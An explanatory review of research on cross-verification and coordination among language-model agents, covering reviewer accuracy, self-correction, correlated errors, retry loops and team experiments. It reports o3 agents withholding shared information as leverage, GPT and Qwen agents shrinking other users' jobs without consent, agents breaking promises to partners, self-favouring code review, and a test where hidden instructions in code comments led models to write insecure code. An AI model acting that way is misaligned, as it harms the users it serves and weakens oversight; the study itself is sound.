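Developers use "cross-verification" for at least four different arrangements. Suppose one agent has written that a merger will close in spring.

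A critic agent comments on a draft, and the agent that wrote the draft revises it. If a comment is mistaken, the writing agent may introduce an error, for example by replacing a correct date with a wrong one, so a critic can lower accuracy as well as raise it.

A judge that picks one of several drafts can't help if every draft is wrong, and even a perfect judge may gain little over a majority vote. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) gave 12,032 exam questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and reduced 128 answers per question to 16 candidates. A majority vote among the candidates was right on 40.7% of the questions, and a perfect judge would have been right on 44.7%. The model itself would have been a poor judge, since its estimates of whether its own answers were right were slightly worse than chance.

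A reviewing agent accepts or rejects another agent's draft. It can make mistakes, such as accepting a wrong date or rejecting a correct one. The system's designer also has to decide what happens after a rejection.

An agent can check work against outside evidence, for example by opening a filing to read the date or running a program to see whether it works. Only this kind of check brings in facts that no agent already had, but it can still miss errors. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using agents for research in economic theory, warns that a numerical check run with a single random seed may confirm a false claim. Like the tests in MetaGPT, checks against outside evidence don't require a second agent.

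### What a reviewer's errors do to accuracy

Suppose a solver is right 70% of the time, and a reviewer accepts 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones:

right and accepted: 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63

wrong and accepted: 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12

Out of every 100 answers, the reviewer accepts 75, of which 63 (84%) are right. It rejects the other 25, including 7 that are right.

If the reviewer shares the solver's blind spots and accepts 80% of the wrong answers, accepted answers are right only 0.63 / 0.87 = 72% of the time. The review has then added two points instead of 14. The same calculation in terms of odds shows what matters:

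odds of being right after acceptance = odds before × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

The last ratio falls from 2.25 to 1.125 when the reviewer shares the blind spots. A reviewer that accepts 90% of both correct and wrong answers has a ratio of 1 and doesn't improve accuracy, although its verdicts would be correct 66% of the time. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends judging a reviewer by its "verifier gain", the accuracy of accepted answers minus the solver's own accuracy.

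The gain applies only to accepted answers. If the system has to answer every question and falls back on the solver's answer after a rejection, overall accuracy is still 70%. To raise it, rejections have to lead to better answers, for example through a new attempt or a person's decision.

### Models reviewing their own answers

Early work on self-correction reported large gains from having a model criticise and revise its own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that some of these experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never revised a right answer. They ran the procedure with and without the key. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and then answered again in light of the review. The figures are percentages correct:

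| | GPT-3.5, school mathematics | GPT-3.5, common sense | GPT-4, school mathematics | GPT-4, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 95.5 | 82.0 |
| After one review | 75.1 | 38.1 | 91.5 | 79.5 |
| After two reviews | 74.7 | 41.8 | 89.0 | 80.0 |
| With the answer key | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.5 | 85.5 |

Every score fell without the key. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 questions per subject, so some of its drops amount to a few answers, but GPT-3.5's drop on common sense is far too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options on that test looked relevant and that the request for a review led the model to choose one of them. They tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and none raised either model's score above that of its first answers.

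The gains with the answer key are also weak evidence of self-correction, because a model that learns its answer to a multiple-choice question is wrong has fewer options left to guess from.

A poor first prompt can make revision look useful. On a writing task with set requirements, reviewing the draft raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements more clearly in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1.

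Huang and colleagues also repeated Du and colleagues' debate experiment, using all 1,319 problems of the mathematics test instead of 100. Debate scored 83.2% using six answers per problem, and a vote among six answers scored 85.3%.

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought and often check themselves before giving an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 chains from each of eight models, on mathematics problems from five sets. They marked each place where a model reached a possible answer and counted everything after the first such answer as reflection. Reflection raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, whereas Huang and colleagues had found that it lowered accuracy. But it used 17% to 48% of the tokens, and over 90% of reflections only confirmed the answer already reached. For most models, fewer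 than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one.

The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. When Kang and colleagues stopped reflection once a plausible answer had appeared, token use fell by 24.5% and accuracy fell by up to 2.9%. That loss could be most of the accuracy that reflection had added.

Reflection seems to matter more in training. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on worked solutions that reached either one or six candidate answers, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The models trained on six scored about 4 points higher, and nearly all of the improvement came from getting the first answer right more often.

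### The same model with a fresh context

A second agent running the same model has the same knowledge as the first, so any advantage must come from seeing the work differently. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The 14 models without reasoning training were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own reply. They therefore had the knowledge to fix many errors that they did not correct.

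Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of this gap. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of errors in its own reply, and from 79.3% when "Wait" was added. With reasoning on, it recovered from 89.4%. Reasoning models generally showed little or no gap. Tsui attributes this to training data, because ordinary training examples almost never show a mistake followed by a correction, while reasoning data often includes such corrections.

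These errors were planted and may be easier to spot than those a model makes on its own. When Tsui showed models errors that models had made, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Checking work in a fresh context takes little compute, but by this measure it misses most mistakes.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found a larger effect in code review. They had models fix software faults and then rate their own patches from 0 to 10. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen working patch got a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one:

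| Where the model rated its patch | Working patch rated higher |
|---|---|
| In a new context, as text from the user | 99% |
| In the next turn of the same conversation | 92% |
| In the same reply that produced the patch | 89% |

The near-perfect result in a new context suggests that the broken patches were fairly easy to spot, so the percentages may be lower for subtle faults. The bias is still a practical problem, because ratings rose most for broken patches, the ones a reviewer most needs to reject. In another test, Khullar and colleagues led models to write insecure code by hiding instructions in code comments. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the resulting patch when reviewing it as its own earlier work.

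More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias, which seems at odds with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have almost no blind spot. But the experiments measured different things. Tsui tested whether models could recover from an error planted in a reply, while Khullar and colleagues had models rate their own finished work.

The bias also mostly disappeared when a model rated another model's patch, even if the conversation presented the patch as the rater's own. Developers who test a reviewer on a fixed set of other models' code could therefore overestimate how well it will review its own code.

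Explicitly stating who wrote the patch made little difference to scores, typically less than half a point out of 10. Labels may matter more when quality is subjective. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), where the criteria included originality, all ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own than as another's. Removing authors' names before a review has no downside.

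A test on a wider range of work gives weaker support for fresh contexts. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model review them in four ways. F1, in the last column, combines the other two figures and is high only when both are high.

| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
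|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6 |
| Original session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1 |
| New session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8 |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7 |

The only reliable difference is that reviewing twice in the original session found fewer errors and produced more false alarms than reviewing in a new session. Song first reported that a new session also beat a single review in the original one. That result disappeared after an audit, in which Song excluded a run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files.

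The model also hadn't made the planted errors, so the experiment could understate how hard it is for a model to find its own. Some of the reports counted as false alarms may have been real faults that nobody planted.

### A different model

Using a different model as the checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Among 71 models on a four-option exam, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a harder exam, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

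Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but only by about 2 points on the first exam and 7 on the second. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, because when the key is wrong, two accurate models that both give the correct answer are counted as sharing a mistake.

These figures could help explain the 40% in the earlier calculation. Suppose a reviewer answers each question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. If it misses two-thirds of the questions the solver misses, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it accepts 40% of the solver's wrong answers. A reviewer that was also right 70% of the time, but made errors independently of the solver, would accept only 10%.

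A reviewer of this kind can't recognise a right answer to a question it gets wrong. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used models as judges, each one overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. A weak reviewer may therefore block good work from a stronger model.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges also favour models that resemble them. They measured how much more two models' answers agreed than their accuracy would predict, then had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

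After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, all nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't remove the bias if the two models are similar. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which could make independent reviewers harder to find as models improve.

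Lu and colleagues made the broadest direct comparison of reviewers, using 37 models on nine kinds of task, from Sudoku to science exams. Each reviewer saw a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. Reviewing helped most when the solver came from a different model family, less when it came from the same family, and least when a model reviewed its own answer.

Reasoning models gained almost nothing from reviewing their own answers. Lu and colleagues searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has already checked its work has probably fixed the errors it can recognise, so a second review finds few more.

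The size of the advantage for different families is harder to interpret, because the average across other families includes many weak solvers, whose errors leave a strong reviewer more room for improvement than its own work does. Two other results suggest that similarity also matters. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Reviewers also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's.

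Reviews helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. They helped less with factual questions, because a reviewer that doesn't know a fact can't confirm it by reasoning alone. Opening the filing would be a better way to check the merger's closing date than asking another model.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the 30 pieces of work from Song's earlier experiment and added models from OpenAI and Google as reviewers. A review by Claude in a new session and a review by a different model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining different models.

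The overlap between reviews is some evidence that mixing models helps. When the same model did both reviews, 52% of the errors found by at least one review were found by both, compared with 37% to 46% when the models differed. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, so using a different model wasn't enough to improve the review.

Together, these experiments favour having a second agent check the work, rather than having the original agent recheck it, in two situations. If the original agent's context contains the reasoning that led to the error, a reviewer with a new context can help even if it uses the same model. If the original agent has already checked its work thoroughly, a different model of similar ability is more likely to find something new. In both situations, the reviewer can read the finished work once, without a long exchange between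 agents.

### Retrying until the reviewer accepts

Many systems send rejected work back for another attempt, which makes a reflection loop. Take a question that the solver gets right only 5% of the time and a fairly strict reviewer that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones:

chance that an attempt passes = 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14

The loop needs about seven attempts on average (1 / 0.14), and the accepted answer is right 32% of the time (0.045 / 0.14). If the solver gets a question right 90% of the time, the loop needs 1.2 attempts on average, and the accepted answer is right 99% of the time. If the solver never gets a question right, the loop takes ten attempts on average and always ends with a wrong answer.

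Retrying raises accuracy on the hard question from 5% to 32%, but each extra attempt adds only about 4 points, compared with 40 on the easy question.

Now suppose the system faces 90 of these easy questions and 10 of the hard ones. The easy questions pass quickly, so the later attempts go mostly to hard ones:

| Attempt | Questions still open | Share that are hard | Accepted answers that are right |
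|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 98% |
| 2 | 25 | 35% | 93% |
| 3 | 10 | 72% | 79% |
| 4 | 7 | 92% | 54% |
| 5 | 6 | 98% | 38% |

The reviewer is equally strict on every attempt. Its approval means less each time because the questions that remain are harder.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, generated 200 programs for each programming task. They accepted the first one that passed a short set of tests, then used a much larger set to check whether it worked. For most tasks, a working program appeared early or hardly ever. The share of accepted programs that were faulty rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and more gradually for other models.

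This also limits how much a weak model can improve by retrying. If its accepted programs work less often than a strong model's first attempts, more attempts won't make it as reliable as the strong model. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they retried.

A stopping rule should therefore consider how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, another attempt is worthwhile only when its accepted answers are right more often than

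c / (1 + c)

When a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 50%, and the loop in the table should stop after four attempts. When a wrong answer is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%, and the loop should stop after two. At that ratio, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. At some higher ratios, the best number was zero. These limits ignore the cost of the attempts, which would lower them further.

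Loops that revise a draft can do better than loops that start over each time, because each round can build on the last, but the gains tend to come early. In *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy at writing database queries rose from about 85% to 95% in three rounds and then levelled off, while smaller models got noticeably worse from about the fifth round. In *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026), a model revised instructions for using tools after seeing what happened when an agent followed them. The success rate rose from 67.3% to 76.6% in two rounds, then fell to 75.3% in the third.

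Some loops keep improving over more rounds. *TableSeek* (2026) has models search collections of tables for evidence, and Qwen3-30B's hit rate rose from 0.201 to 0.392 over seven rounds. A likely reason is that each search can bring in new information. But GLM-Z1 made nearly all of its progress in the first round of the same procedure, so new information isn't always enough.

Hard problems can also benefit most from extra rounds when a model keeps its earlier reasoning. *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) allowed up to twelve rounds, and accuracy rose with the number of rounds for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On programming problems, the gain was significant only for the hard ones. These results are compatible with the table, because there every attempt starts from scratch and the reviewer decides when to stop.

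A fixed limit on rounds is the simplest stopping rule, but it allows as many rounds for an answer that was good from the start as for one that is still improving. Another rule is to stop when the answer repeats. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) combined this rule with accepting a revision only if its score went up, and rounds after the first then added nothing. When the system accepted every revision, Qwen3-4B kept improving through three rounds and Qwen3-8B peaked at two rounds. A strict rule can therefore block useful revisions as well as bad ones.

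*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) found that, for all three models tested, each round of self-refinement brought smaller gains while the cost rose steadily. Under those conditions, the best policy for when to stop uses the same cut-off in every round, and it consistently beat running a fixed number of rounds. A developer can tune this single number on a sample of real tasks.

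The system also needs somewhere to send the questions it stops on. In the example with 100 questions, about seven are unresolved after three attempts, and 92% of those are hard. Handing them to a person or a stronger model makes more sense than a fourth attempt, which would produce a wrong answer almost as often as a right one.

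## Experiments in which agents hold different facts or serve different users

Copies of a model that share one prompt can't tell each other any new facts, so by the *PACE* theorem their discussion offers only extra computation. If agents have different facts or work for different people, a message can contain something its reader could not have worked out alone. Researchers can then measure how much of the possible gain from coordination a team achieves by comparing it with one agent that has every fact or serves every user.

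A single agent that holds all the information isn't always a realistic alternative. Two companies negotiating a merger, for example, won't give one agent both sets of confidential files. But if a team does far worse than the single agent on a task that fits easily into one context, the loss must come from how the agents exchange and use information, not from the difficulty of the task.

### Facts that only one agent has

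Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks. The facts that everyone in a group knows favour a wrong choice, while facts that only one member knows, taken together, point to the right one. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example about an evacuation. Four agents have to choose between a city across a bridge, a town through a tunnel, and a hill. They all know that the city's hotels have supplies, that the town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to the hill. Each agent also knows one other fact:

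- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A huge fire is blocking the truck.

The two facts about water rule out the bridge, and the two about the truck rule out the tunnel. The hill still has a driveway. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), groups of four agents faced similar choices between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. Claude Mythos 5 did best, with a majority voting for the right option in about 85% of 400 runs. The other models scored between 17% and 36%, below the 50% expected from choosing at random, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

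Li and colleagues found a similar gap with 15 older models on 65 tasks. After discussion, agents in groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents did best, at 67.1%, while GPT-5 nano agents gained nothing from discussion.

People also struggle with these tasks. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on controlling communication between agents, cites a meta-analysis in which human groups discussed shared facts much more than facts only one member knew. When Li and colleagues gave three of their tasks to people, discussion raised accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. On the same tasks, discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts. Discussion therefore closed about half of the gap for people and about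 a third for GPT-4.1.

The main problem seems to be that agents don't mention what they know. When Li and colleagues made every agent put all its information in its first message, GPT-4.1's accuracy on a set of 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion after each round raised it only to 24.1%, presumably because a summary can't include facts that nobody has mentioned. Asking agents to share everything was less effective than forcing them to, raising accuracy to 46.7% on the three tasks where GPT-4.1 had reached 23.3%.

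Larger groups did worse. Discussion added 35 percentage points in groups of three but less than one point in groups of seven. The comparison is rough because groups of different sizes were given different tasks, and only five tasks had seven agents. But the result fits the *PACE* model of evidence, in which each additional fact required for the answer is one more that an agent may leave out.

Li and colleagues also tested a short procedure in which, for two rounds, each agent gives one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose to between 73% and 80% for three models, though no one told the agents that their facts differed.

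The procedure probably helps, but by less than these results suggest, because the starting scores look too low. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 17.3% to 72.7% on the 18 tasks. Its groups had averaged 55.0% on all 65 tasks, and 15 of the 18 were a random sample of those 65. GPT-4.1 shows a similar mismatch. The baseline runs may have used a stricter score or a different set-up. Measured from 55.0%, Gemini's gain would be about 18 points instead of 55.

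Telling one agent to disagree with the others is a less reliable remedy. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% on three tasks but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

### Unreliable informants

In a hidden-profile task, every agent's facts are true, so believing a lone colleague is safe. Anthropic also tested what happens when an informant lies. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. The scouts were scripts, not models, and one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As this rate increased, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models, which are smaller Claude models, fell to 62%.

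Telling agents to trust each other more would help with hidden profiles but make lies more harmful. Suppose that the shared facts make an agent think there is a 20% chance that the tunnel is blocked, and a colleague then reports that it is. The agent should update its odds as follows:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if blocked / chance of the report if open)

If the colleague would make this report 95% of the time when the tunnel is blocked and 5% of the time when it is open, the report raises the chance of a blockage from 20% to 83%. If the colleague is equally likely to make it either way, the chance stays at 20%. An agent that gives every lone report the same weight will therefore trust the unreliable colleague too much, the honest one too little, or both.

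The solution is to judge each source separately. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other. An agent can compare overlapping reports to find a liar, but that doesn't help with a true fact that only one agent has. It could instead ask that agent for evidence, such as the page of the filing that contains the clause. Anthropic points out that people also rely on institutions. Agents don't yet have an equivalent of reputation, which discourages lying, or of courts, which discount testimony from interested parties and protect lone witnesses.

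### Sharing information when it costs nothing

Agents in hidden-profile tasks don't know that the others need their facts. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed this difficulty in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* by giving agents a public directory of who has which piece of information.

Ten copies of a model play a game for 20 rounds. Each agent has two tasks at any time, and each task needs four pieces of information out of 100 spread among the agents. Requesting and sending pieces is free, and the sender keeps a copy. Agents earn revenue only from tasks they submit themselves, so sending a piece doesn't change the sender's own revenue, but they are told to maximise the revenue of the whole group. A simple program that always asks, shares and submits at the first opportunity completes about 204 tasks.

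Yadav and colleagues then automated either the requests or the sharing, to see which of them was causing the failures. The figures are percentages of the simple program's total:

| Model | Nothing automated | Sharing automated | Requests automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 94.9 | 15.2 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 92.1 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 95.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 14.4 | 30.1 |
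| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 75.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 25.6 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 80.3 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 89.2 | 99.1 |

OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when the system shared information for it, so it could evidently request information and complete tasks. When the system made the requests instead, o3 did no better than it had without help, which Yadav and colleagues attribute to agents withholding information. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared information readily but was bad at getting the information it needed and submitting its tasks.

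The agents' private reasoning supports this account of o3. In 39.3% of its recorded thoughts, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never reasoned this way. Such reasoning may rationalise a choice rather than cause it, but the difference between models is large.

The result for o3-mini is harder to explain. When nothing was automated, its truthful replies equaled 94.6% of the requests it received, so its agents don't seem to have been withholding information. Yet automating the requests cut its score by two-thirds. The automated requests seem to have changed how its agents behaved, perhaps because there were so many of them. The last column may therefore measure more than willingness.

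A small bonus, worth a tenth of a task for each piece shared, helped o3 most, nearly tripling its total to about 49% of the simple program's. Explicit instructions to request what you need, send what others request and submit at once doubled GPT-5 mini's total. Neither change made much difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already the best.

The evidence that more capable models cooperate less comes mainly from comparing o3 with o3-mini. Across all eight models, general ability had almost no correlation with performance (0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

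### Two halves of a maze

Agents that are willing to cooperate can still misunderstand each other. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave two agents copies of the same six-by-six maze, with about half of the squares hidden in each copy. Together the copies showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on each move and could communicate in any format. For comparison, the researchers also gave both copies to a single agent.

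Nearly all of the 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, two copies of o3 averaged 0.88 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.39. Some of the loss may come from having to agree on every move, since the single agent could propose a whole route and then review it. But the transcripts also contain clear misunderstandings. In one transcript, one copy of Grok 3 gave coordinates with the row first, while the other gave the column first. They didn't notice because the start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same either way.

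The pair of o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 sent the first message and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 went first, it described every square on its map, stated its coordinate system and asked about particular hidden squares. When GPT-4.1 mini went first, it described only the squares next to the start. One reason for the lower score may be that o3 partly copied its partner's vaguer style.

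Davidson and colleagues also tried using o3 for only the first message and then replacing it with GPT-4.1 mini. This worked substantially better than using two copies of GPT-4.1 mini throughout. o3 had seen only its own half of the maze at that point, so its message couldn't have revealed the route. Bringing in o3 after two weak agents had begun the conversation helped less. A developer who can afford only a few calls to an expensive model may therefore do better to use them at the beginning.

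### Programming in pairs

*CooperBench*, by Khatua, Zhu and colleagues at Stanford University and SAP (2026), tests pairs of programming agents on 652 tasks. The two agents add different features to the same open-source program. The features are compatible but often require changes to the same code. Each agent works on its own copy of the code, sees only its own assignment, and can message its partner at any time. Software then merges the changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

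A single agent that added both features did much better than a pair of agents. GPT-5 succeeded on 48% of the tasks alone and 28% in pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 47% alone and 26% in pairs.

Splitting the work doesn't have to cause these losses. In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved 3 out of 10. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs running the best models failed about half the time.

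The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. For most models, messaging reduced conflicts between the agents' edits but did not significantly increase success. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents coordinated on where to edit but not on what to build. In one failed run, for example, the agents agreed on which lines each would change but never discussed the values their code should use. Pairs whose first message contained a plan had conflicting edits 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs.

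The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination broke down. In 42%, an agent had clearly announced what it was doing, but its partner acted as if that work didn't exist. Another 32% involved broken promises or claims that the partner had no way to check, and the remaining 26% involved poor communication, such as unanswered questions. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quotes an agent warning that its partner's plan would cause a conflict, but the partner went ahead with it.

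Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may be part of the cause. Models learn to be cautious about claims they can't verify, but an agent working on a separate copy of the code has to rely on its partner's description of the other copy. The researchers didn't test this explanation. If it is right, letting agents inspect each other's work should help more than encouraging them to send more messages.

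In a smaller test on 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If each agent independently succeeded 83% of the time, all of them would succeed on 69% of tasks with two agents, 57% with three and 47% with four. The actual success rate fell faster, which suggests that each agent also made the others' work harder.

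### One agent for each user

The programming agents had compatible assignments, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents whose users compete for something scarce. It compared a coordinator, one agent serving every user, with a team in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can exchange messages. It also tested silent teams, whose agents couldn't message each other.

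The experiment has 77 scenarios in four environments. This table gives the results for two Claude models in three of them, as percentages of the best possible outcome:

| Environment | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Programmers sharing a queue for testing and merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
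| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the team did.

In the shared-budget experiment, between 4 and 16 researchers each ask an agent to run jobs overnight. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens but the budget is 100 million, so the agents have to decide which jobs to drop. Teams that exchanged no messages achieved only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Teams that exchanged messages did better, but many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Inactive agents, late starts and tokens spent on unfinished jobs were all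 associated with the lower scores of larger teams.

Anthropic saw the opposite failure when agents could coordinate only through a shared job queue. The agents flooded the queue with requests, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

A higher group score can also come at an individual user's expense. In the shared-budget test, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. (A Claude model judged whether there was consent, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgements against people's.)

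Adding a team leader with no jobs of its own improved the score at every team size. When Paliskara and colleagues also told the leader to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator. This suggests that the teams had mainly lacked an agent to set priorities.

**The merge queue.** Four users each want a fix included in a software release, but there isn't time to test them all. The coordinator nearly always merged more valuable fixes first, while the teams' merge order had little to do with value. In the hardest scenario, adding a leader without guidance lowered Opus 5's score from 65% to 38%. Knowing the release manager's priority order helped much more. Teams that had this priority order, a leader and an instruction to drop the last fix averaged 97% over all the scenarios. The coordinator averaged 92% or 93%, but it had only the users' messages and a general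 instruction to merge the most valuable set.

In one experiment, urgent patients call a clinic that has no free appointments. An agent has to book each of them in time by taking a routine patient's slot, and find that patient a new one. Sometimes no single call reveals the urgency. In one scenario, a man on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks only to move next week's blood test. His daughter later calls about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has just given him metronidazole, an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen warfarin's effect.

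When the facts came in separate calls like this, Opus 5's team succeeded 70.2% of the time and its coordinator 84.6%. But in 57% of the cases the team missed, the agent handling the patient had every relevant fact when it last acted. It often booked a later appointment instead of displacing a routine one. Sonnet 5's team had more trouble bringing the facts together, and in more than half of its missed cases, no agent ever had them all.

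Messages didn't help Opus 5's team in the clinic. Across both kinds of scenario, the team without messages succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the team with messages in the same runs. Agents without messages could still read and update the patients' notes and the calendar, which may have been a better way to share information than sending messages.

Three extra instructions raised success from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5, well above both coordinators. The instructions were not to substitute advice or a later date for an urgent appointment, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before doing anything else. The coordinators didn't receive these instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that a well-instructed team beats a well-instructed coordinator. At least two of them would also apply to an agent working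 alone. For Opus 5, all three sets of instructions that Paliskara and colleagues tested worked about equally well, and all included the stricter booking rule. That rule, which has little to do with teamwork, may account for most of the gain.

The original comparison may also favour the coordinator, because the researchers selected clinic scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed 80% of the time.

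In one group-booking scenario, four colleagues have $92 for dinner. One has coeliac disease and has left a note saying that two gluten-free side dishes are enough, so that the others can have proper meals. Following the note costs $91.90. An agent that doesn't read the note may spend too much on the wrong dish.

The team's problem here was mainly timing. Depending on the model, the agent placing the order was sent the request in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but had it in context when ordering in only 47% to 67%. The messaging software delivered messages between turns, so an agent could place the order before a message reached it.

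Blocking checkout while messages were unread fixed 73.1% of previously failed runs with Opus 5 and 62.3% with Sonnet 5. Rerunning the failed cases without any change fixed 45.5% and 30.3%, so the block added about 28 and 32 percentage points. Allowing only a leader to check out made almost no difference.

The team with messages also uses more tokens than the coordinator and all the other arrangements combined. Running 74 of the scenarios once with Opus 5 takes about 3.4 billion tokens for the teams, out of 5.4 billion for all the arrangements.

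### Conflicts over facts, edits and goals

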